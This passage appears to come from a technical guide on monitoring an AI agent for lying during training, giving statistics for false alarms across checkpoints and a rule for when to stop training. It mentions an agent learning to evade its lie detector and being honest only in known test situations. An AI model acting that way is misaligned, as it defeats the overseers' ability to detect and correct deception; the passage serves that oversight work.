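Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. With 300 messages at each of 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one alarm is about 49% even if the lie rate never changes. A practical rule is to label 600 new messages from the same checkpoint after an alarm, and to stop training if at least 12 are lies. This reduces the chance of stopping a harmless run to about 1%, and still catches a rise in the lie rate to 3% about three quarters of the time at the first checkpoint where it appears. A rise missed there may be caught at the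 next checkpoint.

The developer should apply the same kind of rule to the test situations and count false promises, other false statements and misleading omissions separately. The developer should also stop training if human labelers find more lies while the detector's flags stay level or fall. That pattern suggests the agent is learning to evade the detector, even if the overall lie rate is still low.

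After stopping training, the developer can return to the last checkpoint that passed and try a stronger KL penalty, a better detector or a smaller reward for what the messages achieve. If the developer penalizes the agent for lying in the test situations, they would need to replace those situations afterwards, because the agent could learn to be honest only in them.
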